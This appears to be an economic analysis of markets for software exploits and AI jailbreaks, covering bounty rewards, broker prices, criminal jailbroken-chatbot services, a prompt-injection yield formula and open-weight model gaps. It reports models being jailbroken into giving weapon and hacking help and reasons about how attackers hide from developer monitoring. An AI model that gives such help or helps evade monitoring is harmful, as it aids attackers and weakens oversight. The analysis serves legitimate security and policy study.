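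An attacker who has seen an exploit's details could keep them without paying, but the seller would then tell the vendor and the details would become worthless, so the attacker has to pay to keep the exploit working. The seller has no such threat against the vendor, because a vendor that saw the details first would fix the flaw without paying.

The seller doesn't know how much the exploit is worth to each bidder, but has some idea of the range. The best rule adapts earlier work on auctions by the economist Roger Myerson. Let v be the exploit's value to a bidder, F(v) the probability that a bidder's value is below v, and f(v) the probability density at v. The seller should rank bidders by an adjusted value:

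v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v)

The deduction is needed because terms that attract a bidder with value v are also open to bidders who would have paid more. If the adjusted value is negative, selling to that bidder costs the seller more than it brings in.

Guo and colleagues work through an example for Google's Chrome browser, based on prices from the early 2010s. They assume that an exploit's value to the attacker is equally likely to be anywhere from $80,000 to $200,000, and its value to Google anywhere from $500 to $15,000. If v is the exploit's value to a given buyer, the formula gives an adjusted value of 2v − $200,000 for the attacker and 2v − $15,000 for Google. An exploit worth $150,000 to the attacker and $10,000 to Google therefore has adjusted values of $100,000 and $5,000.

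The example assumes that the attacker's benefit is highest at the start and falls steadily to zero, while a fix would benefit Google equally on every day. With the adjusted values, Google's daily benefit exceeds the attacker's after 97.5 percent of the period. If the exploit would otherwise last a year, the seller tells Google about it nine days before the year ends. The attacker pays about $102,400 and Google pays $219.

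Nearly all the money comes from the attacker, so a simpler rule works about as well. The seller shows the attacker the exploit, asks for $100,000, and tells Google immediately if the attacker refuses. The exploit is worth at least $100,000 to five attackers in six, so the seller earns $83,300 on average. Guo and colleagues give an average of $79,200 for their best rule, but that figure must be a little too low, because the best rule cannot earn less than this one. They also calculate that an auction in which each bidder pays only for the loss he causes the others would earn about $7,700, because the attacker's only competitor is Google, which bids little.

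The threat works only if the seller is willing to carry it out. In the simple version, the seller has to give away an exploit one time in six, even though the attacker would have paid $80,000 to $100,000 for it. The model also assumes that the vendor's fix takes effect immediately. If customers take a month to install it, an attacker who refuses to pay can still use the exploit for that month, so he has less reason to pay.

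The French exploit company Vupen may have done something similar. According to Tsyrklevich, Hacking Team's chief technology officer claimed that Vupen "burned" exploits after a set period to move the market. This is weak evidence, because he was complaining about a supplier his company distrusted. A broker who openly threatened a spy agency this way would probably lose it as a customer.

### The price of being the only owner

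Real buyers mind if others have the same exploit, because another owner's carelessness can expose it. In an exclusive sale, the seller promises not to supply anyone else or tell the vendor. The model leaves out this concern, since every attacker in it gets the exploit at the same time and doesn't mind that the others have it.

Hacking Team's emails show two sellers charging very different premiums for exclusive rights. Toropov asked about three times as much for an exclusive Flash exploit as for a non-exclusive one. Vulnerabilities Brokerage International asked $105,000 for exclusive use of a Firefox exploit and $84,000 for non-exclusive use, a premium of 25 percent. Both sellers quoted these prices before any bargaining.

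The difference may come from how many buyers each seller expected. Toropov asked three times the price for exclusive rights, enough to replace two further sales, and Tsyrklevich infers that he often resold his exploits. The Firefox broker's exclusive price of $105,000 was 25% above its non-exclusive price of $84,000, so an exclusive sale would earn it more on average if the chance of a second sale was below one in four.

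For a buyer, the value of exclusivity depends on how much a second owner would shorten the exploit's life. If a second owner doubled the death rate of a $4.1 million exploit with RAND's average lifetime, the exploit's value would fall to $2.6 million, so the first owner could pay up to $1.5 million for exclusivity. If the second owner was as careful as the first and rarely exposed the exploit, exclusivity would be worth much less.

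Exclusivity seems to have mattered most for iPhone exploits. Netragard's owner, Adriel Desautels, told Hacking Team that an exclusive one could cost over $1 million. He said he had sold iPhone exploits without exclusivity, and that the price would be easier to accept on those terms. He also said he had trouble finding iPhone exploits because their developers often had their own buyers.

A buyer cannot easily check whether the seller has kept a promise of exclusivity, because if the same exploit turns up elsewhere, the seller can say that somebody else found the flaw independently. Roberts and colleagues heard that some brokers sell the same exploit to several vendors. Smeets, in an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the result to overfishing. An owner who suspects that others have the exploit will want to use it before they ruin it, and if every owner does this, they ruin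 it sooner. He thinks the risk is smaller when a developer, a broker and a customer have dealt with one another many times, so a trusted seller can probably charge more for the same promise.

Agreeing on an exclusive price doesn't always lead to a sale. Hacking Team bargained Vulnerabilities Brokerage International down to $95,000 for exclusive rights to a Windows exploit, but their emails about the deal stopped before testing began, and the broker later listed the exploit as still available. Tsyrklevich thinks the purchase probably fell through, so the $95,000 is better treated as a negotiated price than as a payment.

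### One exploit, many customers

NSO Group instead made its money by selling many governments the use of the same exploits. In 2016 the *New York Times* published prices from one of the company's commercial proposals. NSO charged $500,000 to install its Pegasus spyware and $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones, so the first ten phones cost $115,000 each. A customer could then add 100 more for $800,000, or $8,000 each.

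In the same year, Zerodium was offering up to $1.5 million for an iPhone exploit chain. If NSO had paid that much for one, the fees from its first two customers would have more than covered it. Split among 20 customers, the price would have been $75,000 each, a small part of the $1.15 million each paid. NSO also had to pay for staff, servers and new chains when old ones stopped working, so most of the rest was not profit. An agency could watch ten phones for less than the price of its own chain, and it didn't need anyone who knew how to use one.

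Governments that bought more than the basic package paid far more than the highest publicly known sale price of an exploit. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* lists total payments to NSO of $61 million from Mexico, according to the country's attorney general, and $55 million from Saudi Arabia, according to anonymous sources. *0day industry awesome*, a public collection of prices, lists €8 million for 12 months of spyware from NSO's competitor Intellexa. Roberts and colleagues report that a reseller added nearly $1.5 million to the price of NSO's Pegasus spyware when selling it to Poland's anti-corruption bureau. These sums also cover software, support and the promise of replacements, so none of them is the price of an exploit alone.

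A customer of such a service gives up exclusivity and may lose access because of something another customer does. NSO also takes a risk each time it adds a phone, since every use may expose the chain. If the chance of exposure is 0.1 percent per phone, adding 100 phones gives NSO a roughly 10 percent chance of losing a chain that costs $1.5 million to replace, an average loss of about $140,000. The sale would still be well worth the risk at $800,000 for the 100 phones.

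## What universal jailbreaks sell for

OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its models. Crowdfense offers at least 100 times as much for a chain of iPhone exploits that requires no action by the victim. But Crowdfense's customers want to use the exploits in secret, whereas OpenAI wants to find and fix weaknesses in its safeguards. Criminals seem to pay much less than OpenAI, and they usually rent a ready-made service instead of buying a jailbreak.

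### What the developers pay

Rewards for jailbreaks are recent. In August 2024, an Anthropic executive told Axios that earlier bounty programmes had not focused on jailbreaks and that many had specifically excluded them (*Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*, 2024). Anthropic was then announcing its own programme, which offered up to $15,000 for a new jailbreak that could get a model to answer a set number of harmful questions (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). Later programmes work in much the same way.

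| Start | Developer and target | Top reward | What wins it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic, unreleased safeguards | $15,000 | A set number of questions on weapons or hacking |
| February 2025 | Anthropic, public demonstration | $20,000 | Eight levels on weapons |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, unreleased safeguards | $25,000 | Questions on weapons |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | $25,000 | Ten questions on biology and chemistry |
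| September 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | $25,000 | Ten questions on biology and chemistry |
| April 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | $25,000 | Five questions on biology |
| By mid-2026 | Anthropic | $35,000 | A set of questions on biology |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 | $50,000 | A fixed biosafety test |

"Weapons" in the table means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The $35,000 figure comes from a forum post, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, so it is less certain than the others.

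Some of these programmes had a second prize, which gives a rough price for universality. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get all ten answers out of ChatGPT agent with one jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first team to get them with several. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same two prizes. Anthropic's public challenge offered $20,000 and $10,000 for the same two results. The developers therefore offered two to two and a half times as much for one universal jailbreak as for several that together did the same job.

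OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but cut the test to five questions and listed no second prize. In July 2026 OpenAI doubled the reward and made the programme permanent, with GPT-5.6 as the only model in scope after 27 July. It gave no reason for the increase. Perhaps its safeguards had become harder to break, or it was more worried about what a jailbreak could do, or too few good researchers had applied at the old reward.

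All but one of these figures are offers, like the prices on a broker's list. The exception is Anthropic's public challenge, which paid its winners. It ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 on a demonstration version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and that four teams shared $55,000. One team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, one with a borderline universal jailbreak, and two with several separate jailbreaks. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, does not say how much each team got.

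The two advertised prizes add up to $30,000, so Anthropic paid $25,000 more than it had promised. Software brokers have tended to pay less than they promised. Williams, for example, received about a third of what his contracts promised. One likely reason Anthropic paid more is that it wanted to learn from all four results, and paying the extra teams cost it very little.

### What most bounties leave out

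Most public programmes still pay nothing for a jailbreak. OpenAI started a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026, but excluded jailbreaks and referred researchers to its private campaigns (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic excluded jailbreaks from its public programme in a policy dated May 2026 and asked people to report them by email instead. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude them, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (July 2025) listed no programme at all for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

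Several of the same companies do pay for prompt injection. OpenAI's public programme accepts reports of it if the attack works at least half the time. Google pays up to $20,000 for the most serious flaws in its most important AI products, including some prompt injections. These attacks fit easily into a programme built for ordinary security flaws because they harm a customer, whereas in a jailbreak the customer is the attacker.

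Google also argues that jailbreaks are unsuited to a bounty because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. If so, a single report is worth little to Google, because fixing that one case would not solve the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's argument, saying that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both would gain from better reporting terms, since Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. Flaws in ordinary software are usually easier to repair one at a time. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*, OpenAI pays up to $100,000 for reports of those flaws, twice its top reward for a jailbreak.

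Rewards for jailbreaks that help with hacking have fallen. Anthropic's 2024 programme paid up to $15,000 for jailbreaks related to hacking or weapons. In the summer of 2026, the company opened a separate channel for reports of hacking-related jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5. As of August, the channel paid nothing, though its other terms were unusually generous. Anyone could submit a report without signing a secrecy agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the finding once Anthropic had agreed on the timing.

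In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given detailed help towards making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

### An outside buyer

Mozilla runs a programme called 0DIN that pays for flaws in other companies' models. It is the nearest equivalent to Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, because it buys from outside researchers and notifies the developer. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists these starting prices:

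| Type of flaw | 0DIN's price |
|---|---|
| Revealing a model's hidden instructions | $100 |
| Jailbreak of a model's safeguards | $500–1,000 |
| Escape from the area where a model runs code | $2,500 |
| Planting false or harmful content in what a model reads or writes | $5,000 |
| Extracting a model's parameters | $15,000 |

The list names models from 14 developers, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and BLOOM, an older open-weight model. It gives the same price range for jailbreaks of every model, but for some models payment depends on the subject. For example, it pays nothing for a jailbreak that only gets help with illegal drugs from any version of Claude.

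The price is low partly because 0DIN does not require a jailbreak to be universal. The programme's October 2026 terms allow 0DIN to rate a jailbreak as highly severe, which would raise the limit to $5,000, still a tenth of OpenAI's reward. 0DIN also already has many jailbreaks. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 from its existing collection worked on Fable 5 on release day. A buyer with that many working jailbreaks gains little from another, as Zerodium found with iPhone exploits in 2020.

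0DIN handles Arrow's paradox by giving researchers a likely price range before they hand over the details. The researcher sends a general summary, receives the range within three working days, and then decides whether to share the rest. Software brokers work in much the same way, but 0DIN sets its ratings at its own discretion, and a disappointed seller has few other legal buyers.

0DIN does not need exclusivity, whereas a government buying an exploit would object if three people had it. When several people report the same minor flaw to 0DIN, the first gets the full reward, the second gets half and the third gets a fifth. Three reports of a $500 jailbreak would therefore cost 0DIN $850. It plans to publish the jailbreak once developers have dealt with it, so it loses nothing when others know.

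### Why a bounty is a poor guide to the market price

Competition between buyers sets market prices, but OpenAI sets its reward alone. It is also the only buyer that can offer an accepted applicant a legal test account, a recognised win and a clear path to a fix. A researcher who takes $50,000 prefers it to his other options, but those may be very poor. A spy agency or a criminal might still be willing to pay more.

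OpenAI's programme is open only to people with experience in AI testing, security or biology who sign a secrecy agreement. Anyone else who finds a jailbreak has no claim to the reward. The restrictions also discourage some of the people OpenAI wants. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote an online commenter who was interested in the subject but thought signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask".

The advertised reward doesn't show what researchers give up by signing the confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, results and messages, with no end date. Anthropic's bars participants from revealing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. A researcher whose jailbreak also works on a rival's model may therefore be unable to report it to that company for a second reward, and also loses the publicity. Toropov asked Hacking Team for about three times as much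 for an exploit if he could not sell it to anyone else, whereas OpenAI gets a similar commitment as part of its standard terms.

In the 2025 contests, only the first winner got the main prize. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a researcher has a one in ten chance of being first and expects to spend 200 hours trying. A $25,000 prize then has an expected value of $2,500, or $12.50 an hour. People who enter for so little presumably have other reasons, such as curiosity or the hope of a job. Anthropic's February 2025 challenge paid an average of $162 per participant, though many of the 339 participants may have tried for only a few minutes.

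An earlier test by Anthropic shows that the prize may have little to do with the cost of the work. In it, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break a prototype of the company's safeguards. At $50 an hour, a modest rate for a security specialist, 3,000 hours of labour would cost $150,000, ten times the top reward at the time. A company that hired people to find jailbreaks would also have to pay for unsuccessful attempts, which a bounty does not cover.

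A jailbreak that passes OpenAI's fixed list of biosafety questions earns the researcher $50,000, even if it is useless for anything else. One that unlocked every kind of help with hacking but failed a single biology question would earn at most a discretionary award. A criminal would value the second jailbreak more. OpenAI also grades the results itself, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers have an incentive to rate jailbreaks as less serious than they are, because admitting a universal one is embarrassing.

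Finally, Anthropic's 2024 and May 2025 programmes tested safeguards that had no users because they had not yet been released. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes giving invited researchers early access for a few days in May. A jailbreak of such a system would have been worth nothing to an attacker unless it also worked on a public model. Anthropic would still pay up to $25,000 for it, because it could then fix the problem before release.

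So a bounty can be well above or well below what another buyer would pay. It is reasonably good evidence only that the developer values a report at least at the amount it offers.

### What criminals pay

Criminals can subscribe to a chatbot whose restrictions someone else has removed. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in November 2025 that one such chatbot, WormGPT 4, cost $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for permanent access. These are advertised prices and don't show how many people paid.

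Others sell access to ordinary AI models through stolen accounts. In 2025, the security company Sysdig described one such service that charged about $30 a month. We can learn little about the value of jailbreaks from this price, because customers still face the model's safeguards. They are mainly avoiding the bill and the risk that the developer will identify them.

The main academic measurement, *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024), is older. It studied 212 malicious services built on AI models. Some used open-weight models without safeguards, and others passed customers' requests to well-known commercial models with a jailbreak attached. The researchers recovered 182 of the jailbreaks and estimated that one seller had taken in about $28,000 over two months, which is better evidence of demand than any advertisement.

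A reseller who earns $14,000 a month and depends entirely on one jailbreak could pay at most roughly that much for each month it works, before any other costs. A jailbreak that lasted a month would be worth less to him than the $25,000 OpenAI was offering in 2025. At $50 per subscription, he would need 1,000 monthly payments to cover OpenAI's present reward. A larger business could afford more, but one that can run an open-weight model for its customers doesn't need a jailbreak.

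Subscriptions are also a poor measure of what a single universal jailbreak would sell for, because the customer pays for a working chatbot and the seller has to replace the jailbreak when it fails, much as NSO replaced its exploit chains. No price reflects demand from criminals who make their own jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, trains its members to jailbreak models.

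Anthropic has acknowledged that a researcher with no well-paid legal way to sell a jailbreak might sell it on the black market. The worry is sensible but hypothetical. A documented sale of a universal jailbreak, with a buyer and a price, would be much stronger evidence than anything above.

### From a bounty to a broker's price

Without such a sale, it is tempting to estimate a broker's price from the bounty. TrendAI found that Crowdfense offers two to five times the Pwn2Own contest's prizes for home routers, and 20 to 40 times its prizes for phones. Applying the lowest and highest of these ratios to OpenAI's reward gives

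$50,000 × 2 = $100,000

$50,000 × 40 = $2 million

The range is so wide that it would be hard to disprove, and there are good reasons to doubt both ends.

The estimate depends on the size of the reward OpenAI chose to offer. Before 9 July 2026 the reward was $25,000, and the same calculation gave $50,000 to $1 million. When OpenAI doubled the reward, the estimate doubled too, although a spy agency or a criminal would gain no more from a jailbreak than before. If anything, a higher reward should narrow the gap between the reward and a broker's price, because it gives the developer a better chance of outbidding other buyers. Applying the same ratios to 0DIN's $500 to $1,000 would give a broker's price of $1,000 to $40,000.

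Even for software, the ratio depends on which reward the broker's price is compared with. Apple announced in October 2025 that it would pay up to $2 million for exploit chains of the kind that spyware companies use, with bonuses that could take the total above $5 million. Crowdfense's price of $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone chain is 2.5 to 3.5 times Apple's maximum before bonuses, and hardly more than the maximum with them. For the same phone and broker, the ratio is 20 to 40 when the reward comes from a contest.

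OpenAI makes its own models, so the comparison with Apple is closer. A ratio of 2.5 to 3.5 would put a broker's price at $125,000 to $175,000. This narrower range assumes that OpenAI's reward has the same relation to outside demand as Apple's. Apple has competed for years with brokers that make public offers for iPhone exploits, and it describes its top reward by referring to the spyware those brokers supply. OpenAI describes its reward as part of its work on biological safety and mentions no rival buyer.

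Choosing a ratio is also circular. The ratio for phones is high because governments badly want to get into phones and few people can supply a way in. Applying it to a jailbreak assumes that governments want jailbreaks just as much, which is what the calculation was meant to test. TrendAI could only calculate ratios for products whose exploits Crowdfense buys, and the right ratio is zero for a product whose exploits no broker wants, however much the manufacturer pays for them.

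Apple's reward is still useful for a direct comparison. Its basic maximum is 40 times OpenAI's, though both companies have very many users and can afford to pay more. The difference could reflect the difficulty of the work, since an iPhone exploit chain takes months, or the harm each company expects from a failure. The companies may also think about the problem differently, since Apple can fix the flaws in a reported chain, while a report to OpenAI may help with only one of many possible jailbreaks.

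### What one jailbreak cost Anthropic

In June 2026 a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released on 9 June. Anthropic lost the use of them for nearly three weeks. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

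On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export controls. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

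The letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, said the company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could use the flaw. CyberScoop also connects the controls to Amazon's report. Hall blames a different jailbreak, which a well-known researcher had published online, but he was writing four days after the order, before Anthropic's fuller account. The evidence that a jailbreak led to the order is solid, and Amazon's report is the better-supported cause.

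The finding may not have justified the government's response. Anthropic tested older and weaker models and found that several could identify the same flaws and that all of them could produce the same demonstration. It called the finding narrow and said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report and said that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what was in it, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Moussouris is a respected judge of such reports, but she received this one from Anthropic.

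Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. The first criterion is how much a jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has. A jailbreak that adds nothing rates zero, whatever else it can do. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find the Log4j flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would rate zero today because every scanner can. By the same reasoning, Amazon's jailbreak would probably rate zero or close to it. Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute, with Amazon among its partners, so it is hardly a neutral test. But it does measure something buyers care about, since nobody pays much for help they can get elsewhere.

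The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so customers still faced some disruption after the models came back.

This cost far more than the available rewards. Amazon's jailbreak was too narrow to win a prize for a universal one. 0DIN would probably have paid $500 to $1,000 for it, and the channel Anthropic later opened for such reports paid nothing. If Anthropic lost only $1 million a day in sales, a figure chosen for illustration, 19 days would have cost it $19 million.

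That loss is a poor guide to what a jailbreak is worth, even to Anthropic. The company could not have known beforehand that this report, of all the minor jailbreaks in circulation, would reach the government and alarm it. Suppose one narrow jailbreak in a thousand leads to a $19 million shutdown. Hearing about each one first is then worth at most $19,000 (0.001 × $19 million), and less if other people are likely to find the same one. An offer of $19,000 for any narrow jailbreak would also bring in far more than a thousand reports.

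No outside buyer gained what Anthropic lost, either. Only someone who threatens to cause such a loss could charge for it, much like the seller in Guo and colleagues' auction who threatens to tell the vendor. Anthropic's public bounty policy forbids researchers from demanding payment as a condition of disclosure, and anyone who tried it would risk prosecution for extortion.

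## Whether a widely used model makes a jailbreak worth more

0DIN offers the same amount for a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 as for one of BLOOM, which has far fewer users. A flat rate may just be easier to administer, but it also makes economic sense, because the number of people who use a model has little direct effect on what most buyers could do with a jailbreak.

An exploit for a popular product is worth more because a spy agency's targets are more likely to use the product, or because a mass attacker can reach more victims. Whether either reason applies to an AI jailbreak depends on whose system it affects.

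### Jailbreaking for your own use

Someone who jailbreaks a model is its user, so he needs only one account and gets the same help whether the model has a million other users or a billion. An agency with an iPhone exploit can reach only the targets who own iPhones, but someone who gets a chatbot to write a hacking tool doesn't care which chatbot his victims use, if any. To him the jailbreak is worth

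value = worth of the model's help − worth of the best help he can get without the jailbreak

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a ransomware gang expects to earn $300,000 with a jailbroken model and $280,000 with the best unrestricted one. The jailbreak is worth $20,000 to the gang. If the number of people using the jailbroken model doubles, the jailbreak is still worth $20,000. If a better unrestricted model comes out and the gang expects to earn $295,000 with it, the jailbreak is worth only $5,000, even though it works as well as before.

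Similarly, Anthropic's draft severity scale leaves out the number of people who use the model. It scores what a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

The most useful model for an attacker may have very few users. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Mythos Preview took over the V8 process with 21 of them, and no other model managed even one with the same tools. In a second test, on 898 flaws in widely used software, it succeeded 157 times, compared with 15 for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6. An attacker would have gained far more from Mythos Preview than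 from any popular chatbot. The main obstacle would have been getting an account, so a stolen login might have been worth more than a jailbreak.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection acts on other people's systems, so here a large number of users can mean a large number of victims. The value to a mass attacker is roughly

deployments × fraction that read his text × fraction that obey it × average yield

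Suppose, again with made-up figures, that a million company mailboxes use the same AI assistant. The attacker gets a message into 2 percent of them, the assistant obeys in 5 percent of those cases, and each success yields $40. He makes 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × $40 = $40,000. With two million mailboxes he would make $80,000, provided he could still reach 2 percent of them. If spam filters stop him after 20,000 messages, he makes $40,000 however many mailboxes use the assistant. Spam filters would not limit him if he put the text on a web page that many assistants visit.

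Deployments also differ more than phones do. Two companies may use the same model but give it different instructions, put different filters in front of it and connect it to different tools. An assistant that can only summarise documents, for example, cannot send money. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) advises companies to list their tool connections and rank them by risk, and singles out those to email, customer databases and financial systems. An injection that depends on one of these connections can work only on deployments that have it, which may be a small part of the total.

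A spy agency with specific targets cares how widely an AI assistant is deployed only because that helps predict how many of those targets use it. Popularity affects the value of iPhone exploits in the same way, so phone exploit prices are a better guide to the value of prompt injection than to that of any other AI attack.

### Selling jailbroken access

A reseller of a jailbroken model earns more as he gains customers, who buy a chatbot that answers their questions and may not know which model is behind it. According to Rapid7, recent services sold under the name WormGPT share no code with the original, and many just pass requests to Grok, a commercial model, or Mixtral, an open-weight one.

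The option of switching to another model limits what a reseller would pay for a jailbreak of any particular one. A reseller with 400 customers at $50 a month takes in $20,000 a month. Suppose that if the jailbreak stopped working, he could move his customers to an open-weight model for an extra $3,000 a month. The jailbreak is then worth about $3,000 a month to him, not $20,000, and the popularity of the jailbroken model doesn't change either figure.

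### Indirect effects of popularity

Popularity could still matter indirectly. The companies with the most users have the most money to spend on training, so their models are often the most capable, and a capable model is worth more to jailbreak. But a buyer who has tested the model's abilities learns nothing more from its number of users. The companies also keep some of their best hacking abilities away from the general public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws, so a security company that qualifies has a legal alternative to a jailbreak.

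Heavy traffic may also hide misuse. Suppose a developer's monitoring software wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, and its staff can check 10,000 flags a day. With 10 million conversations a day, there are about 1,000 false alarms, and the staff can check every flag. With a billion, there are about 100,000 false alarms, and the chance that nobody reads a flagged attacker's conversation is about nine in ten. A large developer can hire more staff or use other models to check the flags, so the attacker's real advantage is probably smaller.

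An attacker who wants privacy can also run an open-weight model on his own computers, which hides him better than being one of many users of a popular model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that monitoring, filters and bans all require control over access to the model. A developer loses that control when it publishes the weights, which are the model's parameters, so it can't watch what the attacker does.

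The third effect lowers the value, because few buyers will pay much for a secret jailbreak if a free one does the same job. More people try to jailbreak a popular model, and many publish what they find. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes criminal forums where members share prompt templates and advice on getting round safeguards.

A jailbreak that is easier to find is more dangerous but sells for less. Anthropic's scale gives the highest score for ease of discovery to a jailbreak that is already public, because anyone can use it, and a score of zero to one that takes months of specialist work. A buyer would pay nothing for the first and might pay a lot for the second, so the scale would be a poor guide to prices.

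Since January 2026, Sophos has also seen more criminals advertising for people who can run AI tools for them. Skill in using a model may therefore be harder to find than a jailbreak, since criminals would have less reason to hire anyone if free templates were enough.

Popularity therefore raises a jailbreak's value because popular models tend to be more capable, and perhaps because attackers can hide among the many users. It also lowers the value, because other people are more likely to find and publish a jailbreak for the same model. The risk of publication probably matters more than the ability to hide, since attackers can get privacy elsewhere, but the owner of a secret jailbreak can't stop others from publishing one. No public sales data exist to test this.

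### How far open-weight models trail

For many attackers, the best substitute is an open-weight model, so a jailbreak's value depends heavily on how far these models trail the closed ones. AISI estimated the gap in mid-2026 by testing GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

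Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed it on an index of hacking ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI found a shorter average gap for general ability. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that the gap depended on whether the test questions were public.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
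|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated network attacks | almost 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, index of hacking ability | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

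The difference between the last two rows suggests that public tests overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because their developers train with those tests in mind. Six or seven months is probably the best single estimate of the gap in hacking. AISI measured gaps of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The gap may have narrowed a little, but these ranges overlap too much to show a clear trend.

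How models compare also depends on which part of the work is tested. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported in a headline that GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos" at finding bugs. But CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Both could be right, because a model can be good at finding flaws and still be unable to exploit them.

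GLM-5.3 is better at exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find them and held back its weights for two weeks while testing safety controls. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed three of 13 simulated multistage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. That was the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, though it still trailed the leading closed models.

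GLM-5.3's safeguards are easy to bypass. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed them between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Anthropic's safeguarded models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But Epoch AI's researchers, who have no such conflict of interest, later used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits and met no refusals.

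In October another Chinese company, Moonshot, tried to make its new open-weight model less useful to attackers by removing hacking data before it released the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the model scored 81 percent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5 percent for a version without this precaution. It still did better than Moonshot's previous model, and early results suggest that it may be stronger than GLM-5.3 at building exploits. The best free substitute seems to have improved within about two months, even though its developer tried to limit its hacking skills.

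### What happens as the gap closes

Suppose a new closed model can do a job worth $10,000 a month to an attacker, and open-weight models can do the same job six months later. When the closed model is released, a jailbreak is worth at most 6 × $10,000 = $60,000 to the attacker, even if it never stops working. Four months later, it is worth at most $20,000. If the gap between the models is four months instead of six, the jailbreak is never worth more than $40,000.

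The exception is a jailbreak that also works on the developer's later models. Each new model can do things that open-weight models can't yet, so the jailbreak gives the attacker a new advantage each time, and they might keep paying for it for years.

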